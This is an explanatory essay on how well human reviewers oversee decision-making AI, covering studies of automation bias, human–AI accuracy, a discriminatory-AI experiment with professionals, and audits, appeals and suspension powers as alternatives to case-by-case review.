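The policy researcher Ben Green makes the best-known argument that human oversight is less effective than promised. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examines 41 policies and finds two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't perform the oversight the policies require, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. Governments feel safe adopting the algorithms, and agencies and software companies can avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

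Suppose the bank's credit model wrongly refuses hundreds of people, and an officer has signed every refusal. The bank can say that a trained employee made each decision, and it keeps using the model. The officer gets the blame, although she had two minutes for each file and no way to see the model's mistakes.

Human overseers can catch a system's mistakes, as they did in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there who answer calls about possible child abuse see a computer-generated risk score for each family, and for a time a technical fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Staff had also heard the caller's account, which gave them information beyond the score.

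This is one office with experienced staff, so it doesn't justify the 41 policies. But it shows that the first flaw Green identifies isn't universal, and that an overseer's success depends on what she knows and what she is checking. Green's proposal allows for this, since it would let agencies rely on human oversight if they first produced evidence that it works for the algorithm in question.

### When an override helps

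An overseer changes the result only when she overrides the AI. Compared with following the AI every time,

change in right decisions = number of overrides × (share where she is right − share where the AI is right)

A human reviewer's overrides improve accuracy only if she is right more often than the AI in the cases she overrides. In yes-or-no decisions, one of them must be right whenever they disagree, so she has to be right in more than half of her overrides.

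The loan officer scored 77% with the model's help, below the 80% the model scored alone, because only 6 of her 15 overrides were right.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the model overall can still improve its decisions, because she chooses which cases to override. Suppose she had rejected the model's advice only five times, when she had information the model lacked, such as that the missed payments belonged to someone else. If she was right in four of the five, the net gain would have been three correct decisions, bringing accuracy to 83%.

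Two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues show overrides working in opposite directions. People received advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

When people decided for themselves whether to follow the AI, they got four fewer answers right in every hundred on the hotel reviews than if they had always followed it, and 17 more on the birds. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own answer.

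### People and AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale by pooling 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI did alone and together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

| Comparison | Standardised mean difference | 95% interval |
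|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

If the standard deviation were 10 points, people with AI would score about six points higher than people alone, but two points lower than the better of people alone and AI alone. Where the AI was already more accurate than people, involving them would lower the score by about five points. An organisation can therefore truthfully report that AI improved its staff's decisions when letting the AI decide alone would have produced better ones.

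The type of task also mattered. When choosing between set options, as a loan officer does, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone. They seemed to do better than either alone when creating something, such as text or an image, but that gain could be due to chance.

Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well the human and AI performed together. This agrees with Haag's finding that explanations add little to a prediction. It also counts against the idea that explanations help overseers catch more mistakes.

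The comparison is demanding because an organisation often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or its AI is better, and the law may not allow it to remove the staff. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

In September 2026, Berger, Burton and colleagues offered a more hopeful reading in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They checked whether participants in the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis had any chance to learn, and found that most didn't. The typical experiment had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Only ten of the 74 papers included versions that told people the right answer after each case.

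When people saw explanations but never learned the right answers, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When people saw explanations and also learned the right answers, the combination tended to do better than either alone (0.30, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48). Perhaps explanations become useful once people have seen which kinds go with wrong answers.

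None of the experiments gave feedback to a random half of its participants, so something else about these studies could explain the difference. Feedback is also hard to provide in many of the jobs where the law requires oversight. A loan officer, for example, may wait years to learn that a borrower has defaulted.

### Why overseers miss mistakes

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by refusing a good applicant because of a faulty score. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system didn't alert them, for example by missing a forged payslip that the software didn't flag. Reviewing the AI's recommendations more carefully would help with errors of commission, but it does less for errors of omission because there may be no recommendation to review.

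Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants. They conclude that automation bias depends on a person's expertise, how much she knows about AI, and how hard the advice is to check, as well as on excessive trust and inattention. Explanations may make a system more acceptable but often don't reduce the bias, and very technical or very simple ones can make it worse, especially for less experienced staff. Romeo and Conti see more promise in designs that get people to check the advice, such as the obstacles that Buçinca and colleagues tested.

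The review can't show how common automation bias is, because Romeo and Conti searched for studies of automation bias and overreliance. They also left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on people and AI.

Earlier research suggests that people check a system less when it is more accurate. If an officer handles 60 files a day and the model is wrong in 5% of them, she sees about three mistakes a day and has reason to stay alert. If it is wrong in one case in a thousand, she sees a mistake about once every 17 working days. Between mistakes she approves roughly a thousand correct recommendations in a row, so she gets hardly any practice at recognising a wrong one.

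### Professionals and a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people who make such decisions for a living would stop an AI from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 Italians and Germans added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a borrowed sum to return. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI model to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" models ignored gender and nationality.

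Then 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some had no AI, some had a fair one and others had a generic one. The researchers warned people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, so a professional could see that being a man had raised the grade and being a woman had lowered it.

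The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. An accurate warning and a visible explanation did not stop the AI's bias from influencing their choices.

However, the professionals didn't follow either AI much, so this wasn't simple automation bias. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following it. Overseers can fail to correct an AI's prejudices and also add their own. These professionals overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, so it did not remove bias by nationality.

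The experiment is a limited test of oversight because the professionals earned money for choosing applicants who performed well, and nobody asked them to prevent discrimination. An officer whose job was to look for unfair refusals might have done better. But real employers also reward results, and in follow-up interviews, professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

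In the Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. This matters because Article 14 of the AI Act relies on overseers to help protect fundamental rights.

### Overseeing a better diagnostician

Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. Suppose a diagnostic system is right in 83% of very hard cases, while the physician overseeing it would be right in only 36% on her own.

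If she and the system made their mistakes independently, 100 of these cases would divide up roughly like this:

| Who is right | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both | 30 |
| Only the system | 53 |
| Only the physician | 6 |
| Neither | 11 |

A physician who overruled the system in only the six cases where she alone was right would raise the score from 83% to 89%. But she would have to find those six among the many cases where she disagreed with the system. If she found three of them but also rejected five of the 53 diagnoses that only the system got right, the score would fall to 81%. For easier cases, where the system might be right 80% of the time and the physician 47%, the same calculation gives about nine cases in 100 where only the physician is right and 42 where only the system is.

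The real numbers depend on whether physicians and AI make the same mistakes. If cases that are hard for one are also hard for the other, there would be fewer than six useful overrides. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that people and AI make systematically different errors, and that groups containing several of each were the most reliable. This is good evidence that human judgement still adds something, but it supports a different arrangement from the usual one, in which a single doctor reads the AI's answer and then decides whether to reject it. Berger and colleagues also note that gains are well documented when researchers combine independent human and AI judgements statistically.

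The calculation also leaves out much of the evidence a physician could use. She can examine a patient, notice that he is hiding his drinking, or learn that a blood sample came from someone else. These are reasons to let her override the system when she has evidence it lacks, but not whenever its diagnosis surprises her, because on these figures a disagreement by itself is much more likely to mean that she is wrong.

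A patient may also want a physician in charge for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The right diagnosis doesn't settle whether he should have a risky operation, and someone has to discuss that with him and take responsibility for the treatment.

### Reviewing decisions or reviewing the system

An organisation can oversee AI by reviewing each decision, but it can also audit the system's results, let people appeal, and give someone the power to suspend the system. Green wants institutions to do most of the oversight that policies now assign to individuals. Under this proposal, an agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for a decision, and the public would have to review and approve that case before the agency could use the algorithm.

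Audits can reveal problems that no reviewer could see. Suppose a credit model refuses 30% of applicants from one district and 36% of equally qualified applicants from another. An officer who reviews 50 files from each district would expect 15 refusals from the first and 18 from the second, a difference that often arises by chance. An auditor with 2,000 files from each would expect 600 and 720, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. Audits can also cover the overseers. The experts who discussed the Joint Research Centre's results suggested reviewing people's decisions to override, which could have revealed the professionals' preference for applicants like themselves.

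Like other overrides, appeals improve decisions only if the person who hears them is right more often than the AI on the cases that reach her. Appeals are more likely to meet this condition than other overrides, because the applicant can supply information the model never had. But people who don't know that an AI misjudged them, or can't face the paperwork, won't appeal, so an appeals office may see only a small share of the AI's mistakes.

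A successful challenge can also change the whole system. Idaho used an algorithm to cut disability benefits, and people who lost support sued. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court ruled that the state's method violated their right to due process. An official who corrected one person's benefits would have left the method in place for everyone else.

Individual review has the most evidence, but much of it is unfavourable. People often fail to improve on an AI that is better than they are, though they do add something when they are more skilled than the AI or have information it lacks. Horvath and colleagues provide good evidence that people want appeals, but not that appeals make decisions more accurate. Support for audits rests mainly on statistical reasoning and on individual cases in which someone found a fault. A government could learn more by introducing audits or easier appeals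 in randomly chosen offices and comparing how many wrong decisions each of its offices later had to correct. Independent experts would also need to check a sample of decisions that nobody had challenged.

The power to stop a system is the hardest of these to test, because organisations should rarely need it. It also depends on the others, since a risk manager who can suspend the credit model needs audits and appeals to find out that something is wrong. She also needs to know in advance how bad the results must be before she acts. Otherwise she faces the same problem as the officer who has seen a thousand correct recommendations, and has to decide whether an unusual month is a fault in the model or bad luck.
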